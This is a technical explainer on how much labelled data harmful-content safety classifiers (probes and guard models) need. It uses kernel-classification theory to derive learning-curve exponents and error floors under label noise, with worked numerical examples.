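# Power-law learning curves for safety classifiers: estimating how much labelled data a harmful-content filter needs

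## Safety classifiers, learning curves and kernels

A safety classifier is a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless under a stated policy. The text may be a user's prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a post on a social network. Most safety classifiers learn from examples labelled by people or other models, and they make fewer mistakes as the number of labels grows. The size of this improvement matters because labels cost money. A team with three thousand labels and a filter that is still wrong too often has to decide whether to buy another three thousand, another thirty thousand, or none.

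Good labels take a long time to collect. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy writers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Training expert reviewers to apply it takes a couple of months, and they then produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold. The team cannot easily predict how much the extra labels will improve the classifier. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) points out that finding out has so far required training and comparing many classifiers.

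The theory of kernel classification uses two properties of the labelled data, the capacity exponent and the source exponent, to predict how fast error falls.

### Probes, guard models and guards that reason

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, meaning the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its output. Training adjusts the probe and leaves the language model alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version. Take the activation vector x_j at one layer for each of the T tokens in a text, multiply each by the same weight vector w, and average:

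score = (1/T) Σ_j w·x_j

If the score exceeds a threshold, the text counts as harmful. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their best probes roughly match a language model at the same task for less than a ten-thousandth of the price. Training is also quick. In *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live model, a training run took about four minutes on a laptop. Labelling therefore accounts for most of the cost of a probe.

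A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to act as a safety classifier, so that training changes the language model's own weights. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, used more than 1.19 million examples to train guards of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody hand-labels on that scale. Larger Qwen models voted on the labels, with a small human-labelled set as the reference, and the votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against human judgement. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags; 1 is perfect.)

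Some guard models write out their reasoning before they answer. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) took about 127,000 examples from existing safety datasets, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 460,000 reasoning steps for the labels, and trained Llama models to produce both the reasoning and the labels. It is unclear whether the reasoning improves classification. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model on the same examples with and without the reasoning text, and got an average F1 of 81.35 out of 100 with it and 81.42 without.

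The Meta group got a more encouraging result with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates. A few hundred examples often did as well as tens of thousands did under ordinary fine-tuning. Na tested only imitation of written reasoning, so both findings can be right. If they are, the number of labels a team needs depends on how it trains its model as well as on what it is trying to detect.

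OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a reasoning guard that might let a team skip labelling. The guard takes the written policy as an input, so changing the policy requires no retraining. But OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

### Misclassification error and AUROC

A harmful text has the label y = +1 and a harmless one has y = −1. The misclassification error is the probability that the classifier predicts the wrong label for a fresh example, meaning one drawn from the same source as the training examples but not included in them. This error depends on the threshold as well as the scores.

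The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier makes one mistake in five texts. With the threshold at 0.05, it flags everything and makes three mistakes, but the AUROC is the same. Real probes can have similar AUROCs. In *Undercurrent*, a linear probe on a single activation vector separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85.

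The difference between AUROC and misclassification error matters in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when researchers moved them from a base model to two of its successors. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful. Kernel-classification theory predicts misclassification error, whereas Wu and Wei plot probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC. No fixed formula converts one into the other, so any comparison of the theory with probe measurements is approximate.

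### Learning curves

A learning curve gives test error as a function of n, the number of training labels. In many settings the curve follows a power law,

error = C n^(−a),

where C is a constant and a is the rate exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log C − a log n. That is the equation of a straight line with slope −a, which is why researchers plot learning curves with both axes on a log scale. The table shows two invented classifiers that both start at 20% error with a thousand labels.

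| Labels n | log₁₀ n | Error, a = 0.4 | log₁₀ error | Error, a = 0.1 | log₁₀ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 20.0% | −0.70 | 20.0% | −0.70 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 8.0% | −1.10 | 15.9% | −0.80 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3.2% | −1.50 | 12.6% | −0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1.3% | −1.90 | 10.0% | −1.00 |

Each tenfold increase in labels lowers the logarithm of the error by the same amount, 0.4 or 0.1, so the error rate falls by fewer percentage points each time.

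Both exponents come from real data, though from images rather than harmful text. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart trained kernel classifiers to tell odd from even handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and to separate two groups of photographs (CIFAR-10). The exponents were about 0.4 for the digits and 0.1 for the photographs, and swapping one common kernel for another changed them little.

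The exponent a largely determines how many labels a team needs. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as many labels, which is 5.7 times as many at a = 0.4 and 1,024 times as many at a = 0.1. At three hundred labels a week, the team with three thousand labels would need about eleven months to collect the roughly 14,000 more required at a = 0.4, and nearly two centuries to collect the three million more required at a = 0.1.

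A real classifier's error may level off above zero as the team adds labels, whereas under a pure power law it would keep falling towards zero. The level it approaches is called the error floor, and the straight line describes only the error above that floor.

### What a kernel classifier is

The simplest classifier is a linear rule, which multiplies each feature of a text by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the text by the sign of the total. Linear rules fail on some quite simple problems. Let x₁ be +1 if a text approves of what it describes and −1 if it condemns it, and let x₂ be +1 if it describes an attack on people and −1 if it describes their rescue. Under a policy against supporting violence, approving of an attack and condemning a rescue are both harmful, while the other two combinations are harmless. No rule of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b classifies all four correctly, because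 the scores of the two harmful texts would need a positive sum and those of the two harmless texts a negative sum, but both sums equal 2b.

The remedy is to compute new features from the old ones and apply a linear rule to those. The function that computes them is a feature map, φ. Here one can take

φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²),

and the sign of the middle feature gives the right label every time. The rule is linear in the new features and curved in the original inputs.

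A kernel is the inner product of two texts' features, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). It serves as a similarity score. In the example it simplifies to (x·x′)², which equals 4 for the two harmful texts and 0 for any pair of a harmful and a harmless one. Notice that (x·x′)² needs only the original inputs, so a computer can obtain the similarity without ever building the new features. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, explain how far this shortcut, the kernel trick, reaches. A kernel classifier can score a new text as

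f(x) = Σ_i β_i K(x_i, x),

with one coefficient β_i for each training text x_i, however many features there are. In the simplest case f compares the new text's average similarity to the harmful examples with its average similarity to the harmless ones.

The number of features can even be infinite, as with the Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, over a distance set by σ. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives its features by expanding the exponential as a power series, whose terms supply infinitely many of them.

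### Eigenfeatures and the RKHS

Many feature maps give the same kernel, because rotating the features leaves every inner product unchanged. For theory one choice is much more convenient than the rest. The eigenfeatures ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on are uncorrelated across the data, and they run in order of variance, from the largest, ω₁, downwards. (Strictly, ω_k is the average of ψ_k squared, since nobody subtracts the mean.) Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions*, define them by the equation

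E[K(x, x′) ψ_k(x′)] = ω_k ψ_k(x),

where the average E runs over texts x′ drawn from the data. Readers who know principal component analysis will recognise it here, applied to the kernel's features instead of the raw inputs. The eigenfeatures depend on the inputs as well as on the kernel. The same kernel has different eigenfeatures on chatbot prompts and on forum posts.

Any scoring function built from the features has the form f(x) = Σ_k w_k ψ_k(x). The reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, is the set of such functions whose squared weights have a finite sum. With infinitely many features, this condition excludes some ordinary functions. Suppose ω_k = 1/k² and every weight equals 1. The average of f² is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so the scores are moderate in size. But the squared weights add up to infinity, so f lies outside the RKHS. A kernel classifier can get closer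 to f as labels accumulate, but no finite set of weights reproduces it.

Real labelling rules may not lie inside the kernel's function space. If they did, one would expect an exponent of about 1/2 in regression, where the classifier's task becomes predicting a number. Spigler and colleagues measured roughly 0.4 and 0.1 in regression, as they did in classification.

### Max-margin and ridge classifiers

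Fitting a kernel classifier means choosing the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ_i loss(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ Σ_k w_k².

The loss charges for bad scores on the training texts, and the penalty λ discourages large weights.

The max-margin classifier uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), and lets λ shrink to zero. The loss is zero when a text is on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Among all the weights that give zero loss on every training text, the vanishing penalty selects the smallest. Small weights mean a wide gap between the two classes, because their closest points are at least 2/‖w‖ apart. Weights with zero loss exist for the Gaussian kernel, which can fit any labelling of distinct training texts.

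The ridge classifier uses the squared loss, (y − f(x))², and generally keeps a positive λ. Because it treats the labels +1 and −1 as numerical targets, it penalises a harmful text that scores 3 as much as one that scores −1 and is misclassified. The loss is 4 in both cases, for example (1 − 3)² = 4 for the first, whereas the hinge loss is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. Ridge is convenient, though, because solving one system of linear equations, (K + nλI)β = y, gives all the coefficients at once. Here K is the table of similarities between training texts and I is the identity matrix.

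Probe builders more often choose logistic regression, as Wu and Wei do for their simplest probe. Its loss resembles the hinge loss in that it is close to zero for confident correct answers and rises in proportion to the score for confident wrong ones.

### Why anyone studies kernels

Few teams would build a harm filter from a Gaussian kernel today, but kernels appeal to theorists because their learning curves can be calculated. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average squared error of kernel regression. Its inputs are the number of examples, the penalty, the eigenfeatures with their variances, the weights of the true rule on those eigenfeatures, and the amount of noise. On handwritten digits, the predicted curves were very close to the measured ones. Telling 0s from 1s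 took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s because the labels for 0s and 1s depended more on the high-variance eigenfeatures. The variances were nearly the same for both tasks. Cui and colleagues did a similar analysis of misclassification error for both max-margin and ridge classifiers.

Kernels also stand in for neural networks, which have no comparable formula. As Canatar and colleagues summarise, training a network from a suitable random starting point becomes equivalent to kernel regression as its layers grow infinitely wide. One kernel applies when only the last layer learns, and another, the neural tangent kernel, applies when all the layers do. Real networks have finite width, so the analogy needs checking for a guard model.

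A linear probe is already a kernel classifier, with no limit needed, because its features are the activations of a model that does not change. Its kernel is the inner product of two activation vectors. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) directly analyses this kind of set-up, a linear model on features that another network learned earlier. The probe differs from the infinite case only in having a finite number of features. Wu and Wei's simplest probe, for example, has 3,584 weights on a model with 7 billion parameters. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested first pass the activations through a small trainable network. Those probes learn their own features, so they are no longer exactly equivalent to kernel classifiers.

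## How the capacity and source exponents set the rate

No learning method improves at a guaranteed rate on every possible dataset. Steinwart and Scovel (2004), in *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, credit this "no-free-lunch" theorem to Devroye. A formula for the slope of a learning curve therefore requires assumptions about the data. Kernel-classification theory assumes that the variances of the eigenfeatures and the weights that the true labelling rule puts on them each follow a power law.

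### Two power laws

Write the true rule as a scoring function f*(x) = Σ_k θ_k ψ_k(x), so that a text is harmful when f*(x) is positive. Cui and colleagues set

ω_k = k^(−α) and θ_k = k^(−(1+α(2r−1))/2),

where α is the capacity exponent and r is the source exponent. The capacity exponent has to exceed 1, because otherwise the variances would add up to infinity. With α = 1.5 the hundredth feature has a thousandth of the variance of the first, and with α = 3 it has a millionth. A large α means that texts differ mainly along a few directions, which makes learning easier.

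The formula for θ_k makes it simple to calculate how much each feature matters. Feature k contributes θ_k²ω_k = k^(−1−2αr) to the variance of the true score, and all the features after the first K together contribute about K^(−2αr). With α = 1.5 again and r = 0.2, the first ten features account for 82% of the variance of f* and the first hundred for 95%. If r = 0.6, the first ten account for more than 99%.

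A policy that bans an entire topic would probably have a large r, because topic is one of the main ways texts differ. A policy that allows chemistry questions but forbids asking for a usable quantity would probably have a smaller r, because the label depends on details that barely change a text's position in feature space.

### The border at r = 1/2

The true rule lies inside the RKHS if the sum of its squared weights, Σ_k k^(−1−α(2r−1)), is finite. The sum is finite when r is above 1/2 and infinite otherwise. At the border, r = 1/2, it becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the rule lies just outside the RKHS.

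The earlier example of a function outside the RKHS, in which every weight equals 1, has α = 2 and r = 1/4. With α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, the weights shrink only as k^(−0.05), so the millionth weight is still half as large as the first. A classifier that ignores the small features of such a rule will make some mistakes, and it needs many labels to learn them. This range of r matters most in practice, because r was at or below about 1/2 on all the image datasets where Cui and colleagues measured it.

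### Where the conditions come from

Both conditions are older than their use in classification. Caponnetto and De Vito (2005), in *Fast Rates for Regularized Least-squares Algorithm*, studied kernel ridge regression and showed that one quantity, the effective dimension, tells the user how strong a penalty to choose for a given number of examples. It is the sum

N(λ) = Σ_k ω_k/(ω_k + λ).

Each feature adds nearly 1 to this sum if its variance is far above the penalty λ, and nearly 0 if it is far below. The effective dimension is therefore a soft count of the features the model can still use under the penalty.

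The two exponents appear under other names in Caponnetto and De Vito's *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*. Their b is the capacity exponent α and their c is 2r. They require the variances to lie between two multiples of k^(−b), and they let c run from 1 to 2, so r runs from 1/2 to 1. With a suitable penalty, the squared error of ridge regression, beyond what the best function in the RKHS would make, falls as

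n^(−bc/(bc+1)) = n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)).

They also proved a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can guarantee that the error falls faster for all data satisfying the conditions. At c = 1, the two bounds differ by a logarithmic factor. Half the same fraction appears below as the ridge rate for classification.

Their range of r covers only target functions inside the RKHS, and many real rules lie outside it. For regression, *Optimal Rates for Regularization Operators in Learning Theory* later extended the optimal rates to r below 1/2, using unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. Fischer and Steinwart (2017), in *Sobolev Norm Learning Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms*, also derived rates without requiring the target function to lie in the RKHS.

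### Error as an angle

To get from regression to classification, Cui and colleagues add two assumptions. The features are Gaussian, meaning that each ψ_k is an independent bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance ω_k. The labels are noiseless, y = sign(f*(x)), so two texts with the same features always get the same label. The misclassification error then has an exact expression,

error = arccos(√η)/π,

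where √η is the correlation, across texts, between the learned score and the true score. If one treats the two scoring functions as vectors, √η is the cosine of the angle between them and η is its square.

The texts can be represented as a round cloud of points in a plane, with two lines through its centre. The first line separates truly harmful texts from harmless ones, and the second separates texts the classifier flags from those it passes. The classifier is wrong only in the two wedges between the lines. If the lines meet at an angle φ, these wedges cover a fraction 2φ/2π = φ/π of the cloud. The correlation is cos φ, so a correlation of 0.9 gives an error of 14.4%, 0.99 gives 4.5%, and 0.999 gives 1.4%.

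Only the direction of the learned rule matters. Multiplying every score by ten changes no label. And for a small angle φ ≈ √(1−η), so that

error ≈ √(1−η)/π.

The error scales as the square root of the misalignment 1−η, so cutting the misalignment by a factor of 100 cuts the error by a factor of 10. This square root causes the halving just mentioned.

Taken literally, the Gaussian assumption is not very realistic. In the earlier example with two inputs, two of the three features were squares, which are never negative and so cannot follow a bell curve around zero. In *Error scaling laws for kernel classification under source and capacity conditions*, the journal version of the analysis, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) concede that the assumption fails for many data distributions and standard kernels, but they argue that the rates may hold more widely. Rates for regression were also first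 derived for Gaussian features, and other researchers later proved them under weaker conditions. The assumption also implies that half of all texts are harmful, a proportion few moderation teams would recognise, because a Gaussian score with mean zero is positive half the time.

### The ridge rate

The ridge classifier's penalty is set to λ = n^(−l), which shrinks as the number of labels n grows, because a larger training set needs less regularization. A simplified four-step calculation gives the same exponent as the full equations.

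The first step is to count the features that the classifier can learn. The penalty multiplies the weight on feature k by roughly ω_k/(ω_k + λ). With α = 1.5 and λ = 0.001, the tenth feature keeps 97% of its weight, the hundredth keeps half, and the thousandth keeps 3%. The changeover comes where k^(−α) = λ, so the number of learnable features is about

K = λ^(−1/α) = n^(l/α).

Here K = 100, while the effective dimension N(λ) is about 240. The two differ by a constant factor, which affects the height of the learning curve but not its slope.

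The classifier misses the features beyond K, which carry about K^(−2αr) of the variance of the true score. The penalty also slightly distorts the weights on the features below K, which adds an error of at least about K^(−2α). For r above 1, this second error is the larger of the two, so making the rule easier no longer helps. Together, the two errors are about K^(−2αm), where m = min(r, 1).

The third step is to account for estimation noise. The classifier has to estimate K weights from n labels, and the errors in those weights add up to a misalignment of about K/n. This noise arises even when every label is correct, because a barely harmful text and a flagrantly harmful one have the same target, +1, and no linear score can equal +1 for both. Even the best linear fit leaves 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the label variance unexplained. Cui and colleagues observe that this mismatch between linear scores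 and binary targets behaves like a large amount of label noise.

The last step is to balance the two costs. A weaker penalty raises K, which reduces the missed part and increases the noise. The best choice makes them equal:

K^(−2αm) = K/n, so K = n^(1/(1+2αm)) and 1−η ~ n^(−2αm/(1+2αm)).

The error is the square root of the misalignment, which gives the rate exponent

a = αm/(1+2αm), with m = min(r, 1).

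However easy the data, this never reaches 1/2.

For α = 1.5 and r = 0.2 the exponent is 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19, and the best penalty shrinks as n^(−0.94). A poorly chosen penalty slows learning considerably. If it shrinks more slowly, as n^(−0.5), the classifier leaves out too much of the rule and the exponent drops to 0.1. If it shrinks faster, as n^(−1.2), noise lowers the exponent to 0.1 as well. In this case r does not affect the slope, so someone who fitted the learning curve would learn about the capacity exponent but not about how hard the rule is.

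### When the penalty is too weak

If the penalty shrinks faster than n^(−α), the formula K = n^(l/α) gives more features than there are labels. The classifier can then use low-variance features to reproduce every target exactly, including the 36% of the variance that no linear score can explain. These features fit the training texts but don't help classify new ones. The noise K/n no longer shrinks, and the error levels off above zero. Wrong labels don't cause this plateau, and a stronger penalty removes it.

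Li, Zhang and Lin proved a comparable result for regression in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*. Under mild conditions, the error of a kernel method that fits its training data exactly cannot fall as fast as n^(−ε) for any ε > 0.

The plateau eventually ends unless the number of features is infinite. Cui and colleagues calculated a curve for a million features with α = 2, r = 1.2 and a penalty of n^(−3). The error stayed on the plateau until the number of labels was comparable to the number of features, then fell again towards zero. By that point the labels determine every weight, and the classifier has no spare features to overfit with.

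### The max-margin rate

For the max-margin classifier, Cui and colleagues find

a = αm/(1+αm), with m = min(r, 1/2).

Their derivation uses a set of coupled equations. A heuristic argument gives the same exponent in a few lines, though it does not prove the result.

Suppose again that the classifier effectively uses K features. The missed features carry K^(−2αr) of the variance of the true score, which the square root turns into an error of about K^(−αr). The difference from ridge lies in the estimation error, which is now about K/n, where for ridge it was √(K/n). Balancing the two contributions gives

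K^(−αr) = K/n, so K = n^(1/(1+αr)) and error ~ n^(−αr/(1+αr)).

The max-margin classifier's estimation error is much smaller than ridge's because it depends only on the training texts nearest the border, called support vectors, which are the informative ones when the labels are correct. Ridge averages over all the texts. For example, suppose the classifier has to find a threshold on a single feature, using ten thousand correctly labelled texts spread evenly along it. The highest-scoring harmless text and the lowest-scoring harmful one are roughly one ten-thousandth of the range apart, and the true threshold lies between them, so the error is about 1/n. A method that averages over all ten thousand texts locates the threshold only to within about 1/√n, or one hundredth of the range. One wrongly labelled text near the border could spoil the max-margin estimate, so the noiseless assumption matters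 more here than it does for ridge.

The full equations explain why the exponent stops depending on r above r = 1/2, which the heuristic does not. In these equations, two effects reduce the learned rule's overlap with the true rule. The missing features reduce it by about K^(−2αr), and the shrinkage of the remaining features reduces it by about K^(−α) times the sum of the squared true weights. Inside the RKHS that sum is finite, and the second reduction is larger. It depends on r only through a constant, so all rules inside the RKHS have the same exponent. With ridge, the exponent continues to improve for easier rules up to r = 1.

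The max-margin exponent is always larger than the ridge exponent. For r up to 1/2, this is clear from the formulas. For r of 1 or more, the max-margin exponent is α/(2+α) and the ridge exponent is α/(1+2α), and the first is larger because α must exceed 1. The gap can be small when α is close to 1. For very large α, the max-margin exponent approaches 1 and the ridge exponent approaches 1/2.

The max-margin classifier is also less sensitive to the choice of penalty. For r up to 1/2, Cui and colleagues find that the hinge loss gives the full rate for any penalty that shrinks fast enough, including one that vanishes. With α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, the penalty must shrink at least as fast as n^(−1.38). A penalty that shrinks only as n^(−1) lowers the exponent from 0.23 to 0.17. The hinge loss has no counterpart to the ridge plateau because it doesn't require a clearly harmful text and a borderline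 one to have the same score.

Other researchers had found settings in which nearly every training text becomes a support vector and the max-margin and ridge classifiers are the same. For power-law features, where a few directions carry most of the variance, the two classifiers have different rates, so they cannot be the same.

### The price in labels

Reducing the error by a factor of k multiplies the number of labels by k^(1/a). For r up to 1/2 the exponents in this expression are

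1/a = 1 + 1/(αr) for max-margin and 1/a = 2 + 1/(αr) for ridge.

To reduce the error by a factor of k, ridge therefore needs to increase the number of labels by a factor k times as large as max-margin does. With α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, halving the error takes about 20 times as many labels for max-margin and 40 times as many for ridge. Reducing it tenfold takes about 22,000 times as many for max-margin and 215,000 times as many for ridge.

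| α | r | Max-margin a | Labels to halve the error | Ridge a | Labels to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | × 203 | 0.12 | × 406 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.23 | × 20 | 0.19 | × 40 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | × 6.3 | 0.27 | × 12.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | × 5.0 | 0.30 | × 10.1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.43 | × 5.0 | 0.38 | × 6.3 |

In the second row of the table, the team that has three thousand labels and adds three hundred a week would need nearly four years to halve its error with a max-margin classifier, and seven and a half years with ridge. With waits that long, the team would do better to try a different kernel, which means different features and possibly different exponents.

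Outside the RKHS, the two exponents enter only through their product αr, so doubling either one helps equally. The table also shows how sensitive the data requirement is when this product is small. Lowering r from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the data needed to halve the error by ten, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 1 makes no difference for max-margin classification. An error of 0.1 in estimating r could therefore be harmless or make the data estimate badly wrong, depending on the value of r.

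These multiples come only from the slopes of the learning curves. The theory's power laws hold for large n and leave out the constant in front, so the rates do not determine which classifier is better at a particular number of labels. Ridge could have lower error with few labels and be overtaken only with many more.

They also assume infinitely many features, whereas Wu and Wei's simplest probe has 3,584. With all constants set to 1, K = n^(1/(1+αr)) for max-margin and K = n^(1/(1+2αr)) for ridge. If the probe's activations had α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, K would reach 3,584 at very roughly 42,000 labels for max-margin and 490,000 for ridge. Past that point, if the labels are clean and the rule is linear in the activations, the curve should steepen towards 1/n for max-margin and 1/√n for ridge. If the rule is not linear, the error should instead level off at a floor.

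### Tests on simulated data

Cui and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial data built to satisfy the assumptions. They drew Gaussian features with power-law variances, cutting the infinite list off at 10,000, and labelled each example with the sign of a power-law rule. They trained standard software implementations of both classifiers, averaged the errors over 40 runs, and repeated this for several pairs of α and r. For max-margin, they fixed the penalty at a very small value, 0.0001. For ridge, they shrank the penalty at a set rate in some experiments and used cross-validation to choose the best one for each n in others.

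The measured errors agreed closely with the numerical solutions of the equations, and both followed the predicted slopes. When the ridge penalty was too weak, the error reached the plateau and then rose slightly at the largest values of n. The researchers attribute this rise to the cut-off at 10,000 features, because the error of an unpenalised ridge classifier rises before falling a second time.

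This is good evidence that the algebra is right, including the steps that rest on a guess. It does not show whether real features and labelling rules resemble the artificial ones. Testing that requires estimating the exponents on real data and comparing the predicted slope with a measured curve, as Cui and colleagues did with images.

### Why worst-case bounds are looser

Statisticians had rates for support vector machines long before this, in the form of upper bounds that hold for every dataset meeting certain conditions. Steinwart and Scovel, for example, state their conditions using three exponents. The first limits how much of the data has nearly random labels, the second measures how closely functions in the RKHS can approach the best possible classifier, and the third measures how large the RKHS is. When all three are favourable, the guaranteed rate comes close to 1/n.

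The bound nearest to the present setting comes from a 2008 textbook, *Support Vector Machines*, by Steinwart and Christmann. Cui and colleagues show that, for noiseless power-law data with r above 1/2, it implies that the error falls at least as fast as n to the power −min(1/2, α/(3+α)). Their own exponent for the same data is α/(2+α), which is always larger. When α = 1.5, the bound's exponent is 0.33 and theirs is 0.43. A team using the bound to plan a tenfold reduction in error would collect 1,000 times its current number of labels, when about 215 times would be enough on data like these. In the simulations, the error fell visibly faster than the bound's rate.

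One reason for the gap is that a guarantee has to cover the worst dataset its conditions allow, and Gaussian data with exact power laws are not the worst. At least some of the gap probably also comes from the bound's use of the hinge loss, which is positive even for correctly classified texts if their scores are small. Suppose we multiply the true rule by a factor c. Texts within about 1/c of the border still incur a loss, so the average loss is about 1/c, while the penalty grows as λc². The sum is smallest when c is about λ^(−1/3), where it is about λ^(1/3), and this 1/3 is the source of the 3 in α/(3+α). The true rule classifies every text correctly at any value of c, so none of this loss comes from classification errors.

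In kernel ridge regression, the worst-case rates and the rates for Gaussian data are identical, which is why Cui and colleagues find the gap in classification remarkable. The worst-case bound is still useful because it holds even when the features are not Gaussian, whereas a typical rate may then be wrong. But the bound applies only for r above 1/2, so it would not have covered the image datasets in their main comparison, where r was between 0.07 and 0.39.

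Steinwart and Scovel had earlier objected to the noiseless assumption itself, writing that it is "almost never satisfied in practice". They thought it nearly as unrealistic to expect the best classifier to lie inside the RKHS. The power-law model addresses this second objection by allowing r below 1/2. But the noiseless assumption is a serious problem for harm labels, because trained reviewers often disagree on them.

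### What is proved and what is conjectured

The arccos formula and the equations behind it rest on a theorem by Loureiro and colleagues. The theorem covers Gaussian features when the numbers of labels and features grow in proportion, but the classification rates require infinitely many features and a finite number of labels. Cui and colleagues conjecture that the formula still holds in that case. The same step in ridge regression is a reasonable precedent, since it led to rates that others later proved.

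If we accept that step, the ridge exponent follows from the equations by ordinary asymptotic analysis. The max-margin exponent has weaker support. Cui and colleagues assume that two small corrections shrink at the same rate, solve for the exponent, and check the answer against numerical solutions and simulations. The agreement is close enough that an error seems unlikely, but it does not prove the result.

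For the hinge loss with r up to 1/2, they argue that no slower-shrinking penalty gives a better rate than a vanishing one, using two further assumptions that they verified numerically. For r above 1/2, they conjecture that a vanishing penalty is still the best choice, because if hard rules need no penalty, easy ones should not need one either. Simulations are consistent with this.

Later theory has mostly dealt with regression. In *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, Bi and Calhoun (2025) propose that the balance between missed features and noise explains the power laws seen in training large neural networks. Their formula for the exponent is the same as Caponnetto and De Vito's, in different notation. However, they assume variances that fall as i^(−1/β) with β above 1, whose sum would be infinite. The rest of their algebra works only if the variances fall as i^(−β). Their extension to transformers,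 the type of network behind current language models, also assumes that the power law in the features survives training, which is what needs to be established.

Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, study where the capacity exponent comes from by assuming a power law in the raw inputs, rather than in the kernel's features as most earlier work did. They take Gaussian data whose variances fall as j^(−α) and prove what happens to the features of kernels built from polynomials of the inner product. When α is above 1, the kernel's variances fall with the same exponent as those of the inputs. When α is below 1, learning depends on an effective dimension of about d^(1−α), where d is the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 input dimensions and α = 0.5, the effective dimension is about 100, so the data are far easier to learn from than the full number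 of dimensions suggests. If something similar holds for activations, a team could get a first idea of the capacity exponent from the variances of the inputs before labelling any text, though it would still need labels to estimate the source exponent.

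## Noisy harm labels and the error floor

Harm labels are usually noisy. Two trained reviewers may both flag instructions for poisoning someone but disagree about a tasteless joke about poisoning. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues add this kind of disagreement to their model. The error then stops falling at a positive floor, and the excess error above that floor shrinks faster than the error did without noise.

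### A noise model for borderline texts

The model generates each label as

y = sign(f*(x) + σξ),

where f*(x) is the true score, ξ is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the size of the noise. The noise changes a label only when it outweighs the score, so it matters most near the border between harmful and harmless. A text with a score of zero gets a coin-toss label. At a distance of σ from the border 16% of labels come out wrong, at 2σ about 2.3%, and at 3σ about 0.1%.

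Reviewers who agree on flagrant cases and disagree on borderline ones would produce labels much like these. The match is only approximate because σ is the same for every text. Real reviewers probably disagree more about sarcasm or unfamiliar slang than about plain insults that are equally close to the border.

Even a classifier that has learned f* perfectly gets some of these labels wrong. Let ρ be the variance of f* across texts. The noisy score f* + σξ has variance ρ + σ², and its correlation with f* is √(ρ/(ρ+σ²)). The angle formula for the error then gives the floor:

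floor = arccos(√(ρ/(ρ+σ²)))/π.

An equivalent form, arctan(σ/√ρ)/π, is easier to use. If the noise has a hundredth of the variance of the true score, σ/√ρ is 0.1 and the floor is 3.2%. If it has a tenth of the variance, the floor is 9.7%. For small noise the floor is proportional to σ, so multiplying the noise variance by ten roughly triples the floor. No classifier that uses only the text can have an error rate below this floor when it is measured against labels of the same kind.

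### Why the excess error falls faster

A classifier that has not learned f* perfectly has an error of arccos(√(ρη/(ρ+σ²)))/π, where √η is the correlation between the learned score and the true one. The table gives the error for three values of √η, without noise and with σ²/ρ = 0.1.

| Correlation √η | Error, clean labels | Error, noisy labels | Excess over the 9.75% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 17.16% | 7.41 points |
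| 0.99 | 4.5% | 10.71% | 0.96 points |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 9.85% | 0.10 points |

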